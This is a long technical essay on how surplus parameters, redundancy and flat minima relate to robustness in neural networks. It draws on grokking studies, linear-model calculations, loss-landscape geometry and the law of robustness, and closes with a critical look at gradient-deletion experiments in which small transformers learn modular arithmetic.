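# Redundancy and Robustness in Overparameterized Neural Networks

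## Extra parameters, redundancy and the kinds of disturbance a network may face

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network, or neuron, affects the next. Training adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Many networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit their training examples.

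One explanation for why overparameterized networks work so reliably is that the surplus protects them. If the training signal is noisy or distorted, or some information is lost, enough remains for the network to learn and work anyway. But each added task uses up some of the surplus, and a network with fewer parameters starts with less, so adding tasks or using a smaller network makes training easier to disrupt. Yongzhong Xu made roughly this claim in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (February 2026), after training small networks on two or three kinds of arithmetic at once. Both "surplus" and "protection" have several meanings here, and evidence for the claim in one sense often doesn't support it in another.

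### How training works

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures the network's errors on the training examples as a single number. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The training program moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, then computes a new gradient and repeats, often hundreds of thousands of times. Computing a gradient over all the examples takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch of them at each step. The batch gives only a rough estimate of the true direction, and this random error is the most common kind of gradient noise. Many training recipes also include weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight toward zero.

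A network can reach a low loss by memorizing its examples. Researchers therefore hold some examples back and measure test accuracy, the share of these unseen examples that the network gets right. A network with high test accuracy generalizes. Training and test accuracy usually rise roughly together, but Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found cases in which test accuracy rose much later. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on half of the table for division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which the numbers wrap around after 96. The network had about 400,000 parameters for some 4,700 equations. It memorized those equations within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half of the table barely rose until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They named this late jump grokking.

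In the experiments by Power and colleagues, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most of the other changes to training they tried. Networks also generalized better with small batches, or with random noise added to the updates or the weights, so gradient noise can help a network as well as disrupt it.

A network's parameter count alone does not show how large its surplus is. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 3.6 gigabytes. Its developers may train it on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or around 7 terabytes of text. The model cannot memorize all of this text, so it is not overparameterized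 in the same sense as the grokking networks. Any surplus it has must consist of parameters that a particular task does not need.

Even in small networks, the capacity to memorize does not determine how training will go. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on modular division, with ten seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices) for each size. Some networks had ample capacity to memorize the training set but generalized without delay. Only the larger ones consistently grokked, memorizing first and generalizing later. Song and Ye's explanation is that as networks grow, memorizing speeds up more steeply than generalizing, and grokking begins near the size at which memorizing becomes faster. These two sizes are correlated, with a systematic offset between them, but the match is enough to show that extra parameters can change the course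 of training as well as its margin for error.

### Three forms of redundancy

The word "redundancy" has long been used in conflicting ways, which Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025) list in a table in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*. Classical information theorists use it to mean waste that a good code removes, while neuroscientists may use it to mean overlap between neurons that guards against failure. Bi and colleagues propose measuring redundancy as the distance of a set of variables from statistical independence, and argue that learning works best with an intermediate amount. Their measure captures repetition but cannot detect a second, different way of solving the same problem, and that difference is important for the claim about robustness. It helps to distinguish between copied units, spare capacity and alternative solutions.

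Copied units are neurons or other parts that carry the same information, so that one can stand in for another. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) silenced all but a random subset of the 512 neurons in an image classifier's last hidden layer, without retraining it. Random subsets of about 100 neurons were enough to keep accuracy on the training images near 100%. With larger subsets, the gap between the test error and its lowest value shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons kept, as the error of an average does when one adds independent measurements of the same quantity. The copies appeared only when Doimo and colleagues used weight decay and trained the network until it made no errors on its training set, so width alone does not produce them.

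Spare capacity means parameters, or directions of change in them, that the current tasks do not use. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, illustrate it with a toy problem that has 1,000 parameters and requires only that the first hundred add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 independent directions in which the parameters can move from any solution without raising the loss. To estimate the spare directions in a real network, they started from random weights, let training change them only along a limited number of random directions, and raised that number until the network performed well. A classifier of handwritten digits with 199,210 parameters needed about 750 directions to reach 90% of its normal performance. Across twenty such networks, the parameter count varied 24-fold but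 the number of directions needed varied by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly every added parameter was spare. The result depends heavily on the 90% threshold, because matching a well-tuned network in full sometimes took almost as many directions as there were parameters.

Alternative solutions are different parameter settings, or different training paths to them, that all perform well. For example, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes some networks that solve modular addition by adding angles, as on a clock face, and others that place the two numbers on a circle and start from the point midway between them. Which method a network learns depends on factors such as its width. A single trained network cannot reveal this variety, and *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) points out that measures of how widely solutions spread are undefined for one network because they compare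 independently trained networks.

Biologists made a similar distinction earlier. *Degeneracy* (2009) uses "redundancy" only for identical parts and "degeneracy" for different parts whose functions overlap in some conditions but not in others. Identical parts protect against a narrow class of failures, such as the loss of one of them. If a disturbance disables one part because of a weakness in its design, it will disable the others too, because they share that weakness.

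A network can have one form of redundancy without the others. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) prove this with small constructions in *Frivolous Units*. Suppose a neuron sends a signal of 1 through a weight of 1, so that the output is 1. If two identical neurons with outgoing weights of 50.5 and −49.5 replace it, the output is still 1, but removing either neuron changes the output by about 50, even though the two are perfect copies. If the added neuron instead responds to something quite different and has an outgoing weight of zero, deleting it leaves the output unchanged, so it is spare capacity even though it is not a copy. Xu argues for a third combination, in which no method could compress the network after training, although training could have reached a good solution by several routes.

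### Flat minima and the difference between generalization and robustness

An older explanation of robustness concerns the shape of the loss. One can picture the loss as a landscape with one dimension per parameter, where height is the size of the loss and training moves downhill toward low points, called minima. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that flat minima generalize better. The argument is that weights at a flat minimum need little precision, so a short description is enough to specify the network, and a network with a short description has less room to fit accidental patterns in its training data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) summarizes this argument before disputing it. Power and colleagues suggested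 that noise helped their networks because it steered training toward flatter minima.

Flatness and spare capacity are closely related. In the toy problem with ten sums, for example, every solution is perfectly flat in 990 of its 1,000 directions. Xu instead emphasizes the many workable solutions near the path that training takes, however flat or sharp each may be.

The problem with flatness is that it depends on which weights are used to represent a function. Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input by a, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies what remains by b. It computes the same function with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 100 and b = 0.01, so the two versions have the same test accuracy on any data. But adding 0.1 to b increases the first version's outputs by 10% and makes the second's eleven times as large. Dinh and colleagues prove that the same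 rescaling can make almost any minimum of such a network arbitrarily sharp, by the usual measures of curvature, without changing the function it computes.

Generalization, measured by test accuracy, is how well an intact network does on new inputs, while robustness is judged separately, by how much performance the network loses when something disturbs it. Xu trained networks that answered more than 99% of unseen problems correctly, but when Xu scaled the total change that training had made to their weights up or down by 5%, accuracy fell to about 1%, the level of guessing. Conversely, a network that ignores its input can lose almost no accuracy when damaged, because it was already doing no better than guessing.

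Researchers have since devised measures of sharpness that rescaling does not affect, but even by these measures, flatter minima do not always generalize better. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, compared plain image classifiers with ones trained with weight decay, with altered copies of the training images, or with an optimizer designed to find flat minima. These additions often led to sharper minima along with better generalization and robustness. Among the plain networks, however, flatter minima did go with smaller gaps between training and test performance. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) still treats flatness as worth pursuing in practice. Flatness describes a network's tolerance of small weight changes, almost by definition, but its bearing on generalization seems to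 depend on how the network is trained.

### Disturbances during, after and throughout training

It also matters when a disturbance acts. Gradient noise and Xu's deletion of a chosen component of the gradient at every step both act during training, so their effects are judged by whether training still succeeds and how much longer it takes. Gradient noise has no consistent direction, so errors from different steps partly cancel, and later gradients can correct what is left. Xu's deletion is a steady bias and does not average out.

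Once training ends, a network has no later steps in which to recover from damage. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) tests trained networks separately against pruning and random noise on the weights. Pruning removes connections at random, smallest weights first or largest first. The noise is proportional to the average weight of the layer. This scaling matters because, in the two-weight network above, adding a fixed 0.1 to b harms one version far more than the other, whereas a 10% change to b affects both equally. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that pruning raised the training loss more than a random change of the same size.

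Using a smaller network or adding tasks changes the conditions throughout training, so the comparison is between different networks rather than one network before and after damage. These networks may differ in more than their surplus capacity. Song and Ye, for example, measured slower memorization in smaller networks. Added tasks can cause gradient interference, in which an update for one task undoes what the network has learned for another. A failure under these conditions is therefore weaker evidence about redundancy than it might appear.

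Disturbances of equal size can do very different amounts of harm. In the problem with ten sums, adding 0.01 to each of the 1,000 parameters moves every sum by 1. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.01 moves the parameters just as far, but a typical sum moves by only about 0.1. A similar effect may help explain why Xu found a collapse at 5%, while *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports a stable loss when random factors, typically of around 20%, rescaled the weights attached to a cluster of neurons. But the comparison cannot isolate the cause, because the networks were different and Xu rescaled the changes to the whole network, while the noise in the 2025 paper was confined to one cluster.

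Training can improve one kind of robustness while reducing another. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) examines a small classifier of handwritten digits after adversarial training, which uses inputs altered on purpose to cause mistakes. The network became more robust to altered inputs but more sensitive to hardware faults that fix weights at zero. Pruning did not make it significantly more sensitive to those faults, although removing parameters might be expected to reduce its safety margin. Results varied widely between runs at intermediate fault rates, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

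## What mathematics shows about extra parameters

The effect of extra parameters is easiest to calculate in a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, as in the earlier problem with ten sums. One can count the model's spare capacity exactly and work out how much harm a given amount of noise does. Mathematicians have also proved several results about neural networks, but under conditions that real training often doesn't meet.

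### Free directions in a linear model

In a linear model with d weights and n training examples, each example places one constraint on the weights by requiring a particular weighted sum of them to equal a particular number. If n is at most d and the constraints are independent, meaning that none follows from the others, the perfect solutions form a flat set of dimension d − n. From any such solution, the weights can move in d − n independent directions without causing an error on the training examples. With 1,000 weights, 100 constraints leave 900 free directions, and 900 constraints leave 100. With 1,000 constraints there is a single solution, and adding another constraint usually leaves none. A constraint that follows from earlier ones removes no free directions, so tasks with a common structure use up fewer of them than the same number of unrelated tasks.

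The same count limits how many weights the model can lose if it is retrained afterwards. Fixing k of the weights at zero leaves d − k to satisfy the n constraints, which is generally possible as long as d − k is at least n. The model with 100 constraints can therefore lose up to 900 of its 1,000 weights and still satisfy every constraint, while the model with 900 constraints can lose only 100. Without retraining, the count does not guarantee that the model can lose any weights, because deleting one that the current solution relies on changes the sums.

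Moving the weights along a free direction doesn't change the model's answers on the training examples, but it can change its answers to new inputs. *The Power of Interpolation* (Ma, Bassily and Belkin, 2017) shows that training does not correct this in the linear case. Each example's gradient is a multiple of that example's inputs, so stochastic gradient descent never moves the weights in a free direction, and the random starting weights' components in those directions stay unchanged.

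### How much harm random noise does

Suppose the model has reached a perfect solution and noise then changes its weights. The error on an example is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the corresponding input. Suppose also that the constraints are orthonormal, meaning each example's list of inputs has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The sum of squared errors then equals the squared length of the part of the noise that lies in the n constrained directions.

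Noise with no preferred direction spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over all d directions. If its length is R, each direction receives an average of R²/d, and the expected sum of squared errors is R² × n/d. If the noise instead changes each weight independently with variance s², each direction receives an average of s², and the expected sum is n × s², which doesn't depend on d.

| Weights (d) | Constraints (n) | Expected error, noise of total length 1 | Expected error, noise of variance 0.01 per weight |
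|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 900 | 0.09 | 9 |

Noise of fixed total length does a tenth as much harm to a model with ten times as many weights, but noise of fixed size per weight harms both models equally, because its squared length also grows tenfold. Experiments that compare models of different sizes can therefore show a large benefit from extra parameters or none, depending on which quantity the experimenter holds fixed. Noise proportional to the size of the weights can behave in either way. If larger models have smaller individual weights, so that the length of the whole list of weights stays the same, then 10% noise also has the same total length and does less harm to the larger model. If the typical weight does not shrink, 10% noise acts like noise of fixed size per weight.

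The total harm grows with the number of constraints n, but the average harm per constraint is R²/d or s², neither of which depends on n. Adding tasks in this model therefore doesn't make any one task more fragile. The claim that a fuller network is more brittle needs some mechanism beyond the number of tasks, and the linear model offers two candidates. First, a fuller model has fewer directions left in which to recover by retraining. Second, when constraints nearly contradict each other, satisfying them all can require very large weights, which makes noise proportional to the weights large as well.

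In real data, a few directions are much stronger than the rest, so the constraints from the data are not orthonormal. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) shows this in images, text and sound, measuring a direction's strength by how much the inputs vary along it. In the paper's model of such data, the strengths fall geometrically. If each direction has 90% of the strength of the one before it, the strengths of the first 100 add up to about ten times that of the strongest, and those of the first 900 add up to practically the same amount. With either 100 or 900 constraints, random noise then does about as much harm as if ten directions were fully constrained and the others free. The weak directions also take longer to learn, because each training step removes a fraction of the error proportional to the direction's strength.

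A weight direction can therefore be nearly free, and the dimension count d − n, which includes only fully free directions, can greatly understate the practical surplus. Mao and colleagues prove their results for linear models and some close relatives, but they also cite measurements on deep networks with 0.6 million to 50 million weights. As these networks trained, their predictions stayed close to a common surface, and 50 dimensions captured 98% of the structure in the distances between the predictions. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the task, since networks of that size can also fit random labels.

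### How extra neurons multiply and connect the solutions

Networks have another source of surplus that a linear model lacks. Suppose a neuron has a list of incoming weights w and an outgoing weight a. Two neurons can replace it if both have the incoming weights w and their outgoing weights add up to a. If a is 1, the two outgoing weights could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. The network computes the same function in every case, so one solution of the smaller network becomes a line of solutions in the larger one. Some solutions on the line are less robust than others, because copies with large opposing weights cannot replace each other, as in the example from Casper and colleagues.

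A network can also contain a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, whose incoming weights can then take any values. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, use both constructions to describe the minima of wider networks. They start from a network with one hidden layer and just enough neurons to reach zero loss, and assume it can do so in only one way, apart from reordering the neurons. Two neurons have two orderings, which give two isolated minima. Adding a third neuron turns these into 12 flat sets of minima, all of them connected. Six contain a neuron with a zero outgoing weight, and the other six contain a pair of copies. Going from three neurons to four turns 6 isolated minima into 60 sets, again all connected.

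A spare neuron lets a network with zero loss put its neurons in any order without the loss rising above zero, much as the empty square in a sliding puzzle lets the tiles move. The spare neuron's incoming weights first move until they match those of a working neuron. This doesn't change the network's output, because the spare neuron's outgoing weight is zero. The working neuron's outgoing weight then shifts gradually to the copy, with the sum of the two outgoing weights held constant. The original neuron is now spare, and the process can repeat. In networks with several hidden layers, one extra neuron per layer is enough.

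Splitting neurons also creates obstacles to training. Suppose a network has one neuron too few and has settled at the best solution it can reach, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not. If one of its neurons is split in two, the gradient for each copy is a multiple of the original neuron's gradient, so it is also zero. The larger network therefore has a critical point there, where the gradient gives training no direction to follow. Most such points are probably saddles, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, but a few may be local minima.

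Şimşek and colleagues count both kinds of set. In a network of m neurons, the number of critical sets that come from a solution with r neurons equals the number of ways to assign the m neurons to r roles with every role filled. The count for the minima includes these arrangements with r set to the smallest sufficient width, plus all the arrangements with leftover neurons whose outgoing weights cancel. A little overparameterization increases the critical sets, which are obstacles, faster than the minima, but a lot of it increases the minima faster. If the smallest sufficient width is 30, each distinct best solution with 29 neurons gives a 31-neuron network about 6.6 times as many critical sets as it has sets of minima. A network with 300 neurons has at most about 4 critical sets for every 100,000 sets of minima, provided that the smaller networks do not have too many distinct critical points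 of their own.

Their experiments follow the same pattern. They trained networks from 50 random starting points to imitate a fixed network of four neurons. Only some runs reached zero loss with five neurons, but they consistently did with 45. But the number of sets doesn't measure the probability of reaching them, because it leaves out how many starting points lead to each one. The proof that there are no other minima also requires unlimited training data and an unusual activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its response), so the count may leave out some solutions of ordinary networks.

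### Why batch noise vanishes at an exact fit

Extra parameters can also remove the noise that the choice of batch adds to the gradient. The training loss is the average of the losses on the individual examples, none of which can be negative. If some setting of the weights fits every example exactly, each of these losses is zero there. Since zero is the lowest value each loss can take, its gradient is also zero. The gradient on any batch is an average of these gradients, so it is zero whichever examples the batch contains.

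When a model cannot fit every example, training on small batches can keep its weights moving. For example, a model with one weight might have two training examples, one requiring the weight to be 0 and the other 2. The average squared error is lowest at 1, where the two gradients cancel, but a batch of one example includes only one of those gradients. If each step moves the weight 20% of the way toward the target of a randomly drawn example, the weight never settles, and its typical distance from 1 stays at about 0.33. If the model has a second weight that affects only the second example, that example instead requires the two weights to add up to 2. The model can then fit both examples with a first weight of 0 and a second weight of 2. Both gradients are zero at those values, so the weights can settle there.

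Ma and colleagues call an exact fit of this kind interpolation, and they prove that it makes stochastic gradient descent converge fast for convex losses, which have no separate valleys. With steps of constant size, the bound on the expected loss shrinks by the same factor at every step. Near the solution, batch noise shrinks along with the remaining error, so it does not prevent this. Without interpolation, the steps generally have to keep getting smaller, which slows training. Their general theorem assumes a single best solution, which an overparameterized linear model does not have. For squared errors, however, they obtain the same kind of result by leaving out the free directions.

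They also find a critical batch size. Up to that size, one step with a batch of m examples achieves about as much as m steps with one example each. Beyond it, a larger batch adds little. In their experiments, the critical size was typically several orders of magnitude smaller than the dataset. A model that can fit all its training data can therefore learn efficiently from a tiny fraction of that data at each step.

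Label noise breaks the argument if it makes an exact fit impossible, as when the same input appears with two different labels or when training draws a new random label each time an example comes up. The gradients of the individual examples then no longer all vanish at the best solution. If the wrong labels are fixed and the inputs are distinct, a large enough network can memorize the errors, and its batch noise will still vanish. Noise that a researcher deliberately adds to the updates remains, because its size does not depend on how well the network fits. In a linear model, the gradient keeps counteracting this noise in the constrained directions, but the noise builds up in the free directions. It causes no training error there, but it can change the model's answers to new inputs.

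Weight decay also breaks the argument. At the minimum of the loss with weight decay, the decay term balances the average of the examples' gradients, so those gradients cannot all be zero. Most of the grokking experiments use weight decay, and language models train on text in which the same words can continue in many ways. Extra parameters cannot completely eliminate batch noise in either case.

### The law of robustness for changes to the input

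The results so far concern changes to the weights or the gradient. A different line of work asks how many parameters a network needs if small changes to its inputs are to cause only small changes in its output. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. Let p be the number of parameters, n the number of training examples and d the number of input values per example (d no longer counts the weights). If a function f fits noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow, then, with high probability over the random choice of the training data and apart from logarithmic factors,

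Lip(f) ≥ constant × (ε/σ) × √(nd/p).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, and ε is the amount by which the average squared training error falls below σ². With 10,000 examples of 100 input values each, a model with 10,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of order 10. Lowering the constant to order 1 takes about a million parameters. In general, a model needs roughly n parameters to fit n examples of d input values each, and roughly nd to fit them smoothly.

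The theorem has three main assumptions. The labels must contain noise, since otherwise a smooth function with few parameters might fit them perfectly. The parameters must not be extremely large, and small changes to them must have a limited effect on the function. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function without steep slopes takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or drawn from a high-dimensional bell curve have this property.

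The proof considers random labels equal to +1 or −1 and one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, this function must take at least one of the two values on only a very small share of inputs, about exp(−d/L²). The chance that it matches all n labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithms. For a fair chance that at least one of them fits the data, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

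Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Networks that resisted altered inputs had between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, and the law gave an estimate of 1 to 10 million. They called this comparison highly speculative because it depends on a guess about how many dimensions the images really have. The law does not require a model to be large to be smooth if training stops before the model fits the noise in its labels.

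Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness, because the law only rules out smooth fits by smaller models. Robustness also depends on the kind of model. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) study two simplified models. The first is a random-features model, in which training adjusts only the last layer and leaves the first at its random starting values. They prove that, for a wide class of activation functions and data of high enough dimension, this model's sensitivity to its inputs grows with the number of training examples, however many neurons it has. The second model approximates a network by its behavior near its starting weights. Its sensitivity does fall to the limit that the law allows, provided that the activation function treats positive and negative inputs alike.

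A theorem from July 2026 shows this for copied units. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons respond in straight-line pieces, with no limit on the size of the weights. (Bubeck and Sellke had shown that the law fails with two hidden layers and unlimited weights.) In one version of the theorem, the number of places where the function bends replaces the number of neurons. A hundred neurons of the most common type, ReLU, bend the function in at most a hundred places. Splitting each neuron into ten copies gives a network of a thousand neurons with the same bends and the same lower limit on its Lipschitz constant. Copies may help a network survive the loss of a neuron, but they do not make its response to inputs smoother.

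The same limit applies to pruned networks at their reduced size. Bubeck and Sellke show that if only s of the weights can differ from zero, s replaces p in the law, up to a logarithmic factor. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, describes a 2024 refinement by Kumar, Luo and Sellke, in which the effective number of parameters also includes the information that the choice of surviving weights carries about the data. Peter's own theorem extends the law to inputs with more frequent extreme values than isoperimetry permits. For these inputs, the original limit still holds when the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. Above that, the theorem guarantees only a weaker limit, and Peter proves that some weakening is unavoidable for some data and extremely large models.

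For classifiers, the Lipschitz constant has the same defect as simple measures of flatness. A classifier picks the category with the highest score, so multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the slopes 100 times as steep without changing any decision. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead measure stability by the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the network would classify differently. They again find that a stable classifier with a near-perfect fit needs on the order of nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, both this stability and test accuracy rose with the network's width.

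They suggest that the result may help explain why language models generalize, since these models have enough capacity to reach almost zero training loss. This is doubtful for a model trained on trillions of tokens, because such a model cannot memorize all of its text and has far fewer than nd parameters.

### Redundant directions can slow training down

Surplus parameters can also make training harder. The gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, and the gradient for its outgoing weight is proportional to its response. A neuron whose weights are all close to zero therefore receives almost no gradient and may stay useless for a long time. Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical and function as a single neuron unless an outside disturbance separates them. Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in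 *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, argue that training slows near such states as well as at them. They add a third case, in which the responses of some neurons are nearly weighted sums of the responses of others. In all three cases, the network can learn in fewer useful directions than its parameter count suggests.

To test this, Orhan and Pitkow trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and batches. Each had 30 hidden layers of 128 neurons and learned to classify small photographs from CIFAR-100. They then compared the ten networks that learned best with the ten that learned worst. Neurons in the worst networks had smaller incoming weights, resembled each other more closely and were more often close to weighted sums of one another. Because these differences could be a result of poor training rather than its cause, Orhan and Pitkow also pushed each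 neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, toward a different random target. This prevents neurons from becoming identical. It improved training, but an ordinary penalty on the size of the biases did not.

Skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, improved training even more. But they also stop the gradient from fading as it passes back through many layers, so not all of their benefit comes from removing redundancy. Networks with skip connections had fewer redundant directions early in training, but seemed to have slightly more than the others by the end. Redundancy may therefore hinder a network while it is learning but be harmless afterward.

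*Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (2023) studies networks that learn to imitate one ReLU neuron. It proves that when the learning network has two or more neurons, gradient descent still reaches a perfect solution, but the loss after t steps falls only in proportion to 1/t³, instead of by a constant factor per step. Reducing the loss a thousandfold then requires ten times as many steps in total. The fast convergence that Ma and colleagues proved for convex losses therefore does not carry over to networks in general, even when an exact fit exists and there is no noise.

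Small networks can also get stuck at the critical points that neuron splitting creates. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks of one to five neurons without biases on a problem with two inputs. Between 10% and 30% of the runs ended with duplicated neurons, at a loss that a smaller network could have reached. Adding biases removed almost all of these traps.

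In networks with biases, Martinelli and colleagues instead found long channels along which the loss falls extremely slowly. Along a channel, the incoming weights of two neurons grow more alike while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. For example, the outgoing weights might be 500.5 and −499.5, with incoming weights that differ by only 0.002. The two large signals nearly cancel, leaving a small remainder that neither neuron could compute alone, so neither can replace the other despite their similar incoming weights. Networks in these channels reached losses similar to those at ordinary minima.

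## Deleting part of the gradient while a transformer learns two or three tasks

Wide networks have many connected solutions, but a training run may still be unable to reach a different one when something blocks its usual path. In a multi-task study, Xu tried to test whether it can by weakening part of the gradient at every step and comparing networks learning two tasks with networks learning three.

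### The networks and their tasks

Each network is a two-layer transformer that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 96 as input. The two-task version has one output layer for their sum modulo 97 and another for their product, and both tasks share the rest of the network. The three-task version adds an output layer for the sum of the two squares. This raises the parameter count from about 303,000 to 315,000, but the shared part stays the same size. Training uses half of the 9,409 possible pairs and minimizes the sum of the tasks' losses. A task's grokking time is the first step at which its test accuracy reaches 90%.

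At the strongest weight decay setting, 1.0, the two-task networks took about 13,000 steps on average to grok. Single-task networks of almost the same design took about 2,900 steps for addition and 2,600 for multiplication, according to a companion paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026). Learning both together took nearly five times as long. Without weight decay, the multi-task networks never generalized. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), a later paper in the series, reports the same result for six multi-task runs with weight decay and six without.

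### The main directions of a training path

To describe the path that a network's weights take, Xu saved the weights every 100 or 200 steps and subtracted the starting weights from each saved copy. This gives up to 100 displacements, each a list of about 300,000 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of their total squared length, then the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Xu rebuilt the final network from the first k directions:

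θₖ = θ₀ + (v₁·Δθ)v₁ + … + (vₖ·Δθ)vₖ.

Here θ₀ is the list of starting weights, Δθ is the total change during training, and v₁ to vₖ are the directions. The reconstruction threshold, k*, is the smallest k at which every task exceeds 90% test accuracy. It ranged from 5 to 10 for two tasks and from 3 to 8 for three.

These numbers are far smaller than 300,000, but they do not measure spare capacity. Li and colleagues chose random directions before training and asked how many a network needed. Xu took directions from a path that already ended at the solution, so k* measures how few directions are enough to describe that path after training.

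The first direction accounts for about 90% or more of the squared displacement. In one three-task network, this direction alone gave 20% accuracy on addition and 48% on the sum of squares, when guessing would give 1%. Three directions gave between 74% and 95%, depending on the task. These detailed results do not support Xu's claims that the first direction is due to memorization and that the first three contribute nothing to generalization.

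Weight decay could also explain the first direction. At the strongest setting, it multiplies each weight by 0.999 per step, so after 14,000 steps less than a millionth of the starting value remains. Every late copy of the weights has therefore lost the same random starting values. If those values were large, this shared loss could make up much of the first direction, whatever the network had memorized.

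### What the deletion removes

At each step, Xu split the gradient g into a part along the main directions, g∥, and the remainder, g⊥, and then subtracted a fraction f of the remainder:

g_new = g − f·g⊥, where g⊥ = g − B(Bᵀg).

The columns of B are the main directions. If the gradient were (3, 4) and the only main direction were the first axis, g⊥ would be (0, 4), and deleting 25% of g⊥ would change the gradient to (3, 3).

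The single-task companion paper describes how to choose the directions. Xu first trained a network without altering its gradient and took the top two directions for each of its eight attention matrices, which control how the transformer combines information from its two inputs. This gave 16 directions in a space of about 290,000 dimensions. A new run then used the altered gradient from step 500 onward, after memorization. More than half of the parameters lie outside the attention matrices, so their entire gradient belongs to g⊥ with this method.

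Xu did not measure what share of the gradient g⊥ contains in the deletion runs, though this share is crucial. The multi-task paper describes the orthogonal updates as less than 1% of the gradient's variance, but that figure appears to come from the training path, where the directions outside the main ones hold 0.2% to 0.8% of the squared displacement. Their share of a single gradient can be completely different. Suppose a walker takes 10,000 steps, each going 1 meter north and 10 meters left or right at random. The walker ends up 10,000 meters north and typically about 1,000 meters to one side. Sideways movement then makes up about 1% of the squared displacement but about 99% of the squared length of every step.

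With only 16 main directions, g⊥ may well be nearly the whole gradient. In a related measurement that supports this, Xu compared the weights after two gradient steps with the weights after the same steps in reverse order, and found that less than 5% of the length of the difference lay along the main directions. But this difference measures curvature, and the gradient could be distributed differently.

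### What AdamW does to the altered gradient

The networks train with AdamW, which rescales the gradient before using it. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Halving all the gradients halves both the numerator and the denominator, so the steps stay the same. AdamW applies weight decay separately, so it does not change either average.

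This alters the meaning of the deletion. The formula for the new gradient can be rearranged as

g − f·g⊥ = (1 − f) × [g⊥ + g∥/(1 − f)].

AdamW cancels the common factor 1 − f, apart from a short adjustment when the deletion begins and small effects from a constant in its formula and a cap on the gradient's length. This leaves the original gradient with its main part, g∥, enlarged. Deleting 1% of g⊥ is therefore nearly equivalent to enlarging g∥ by 1%. Deleting 10% effectively enlarges g∥ by 11%, deleting 25% enlarges it by 33%, and deleting 50% doubles it. In the example above, AdamW treats a steady gradient of (3, 3) like one of (4, 4), so the deletion leaves the second component intact and strengthens the first.

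Xu's control experiment fits this analysis. It replaced the main directions with 16 random ones, which on average contain about 0.006% of a gradient's squared length. Deleting 75% of g⊥ therefore shrank almost the entire gradient to a quarter of its size, but grokking times changed by fewer than 50 steps. With the real main directions, the same deletion delayed grokking by 20% to 25%, and the effect appeared in all four operations tested. The direction of the change clearly matters, but successful training after such a deletion does not necessarily show that the network can learn with less information.

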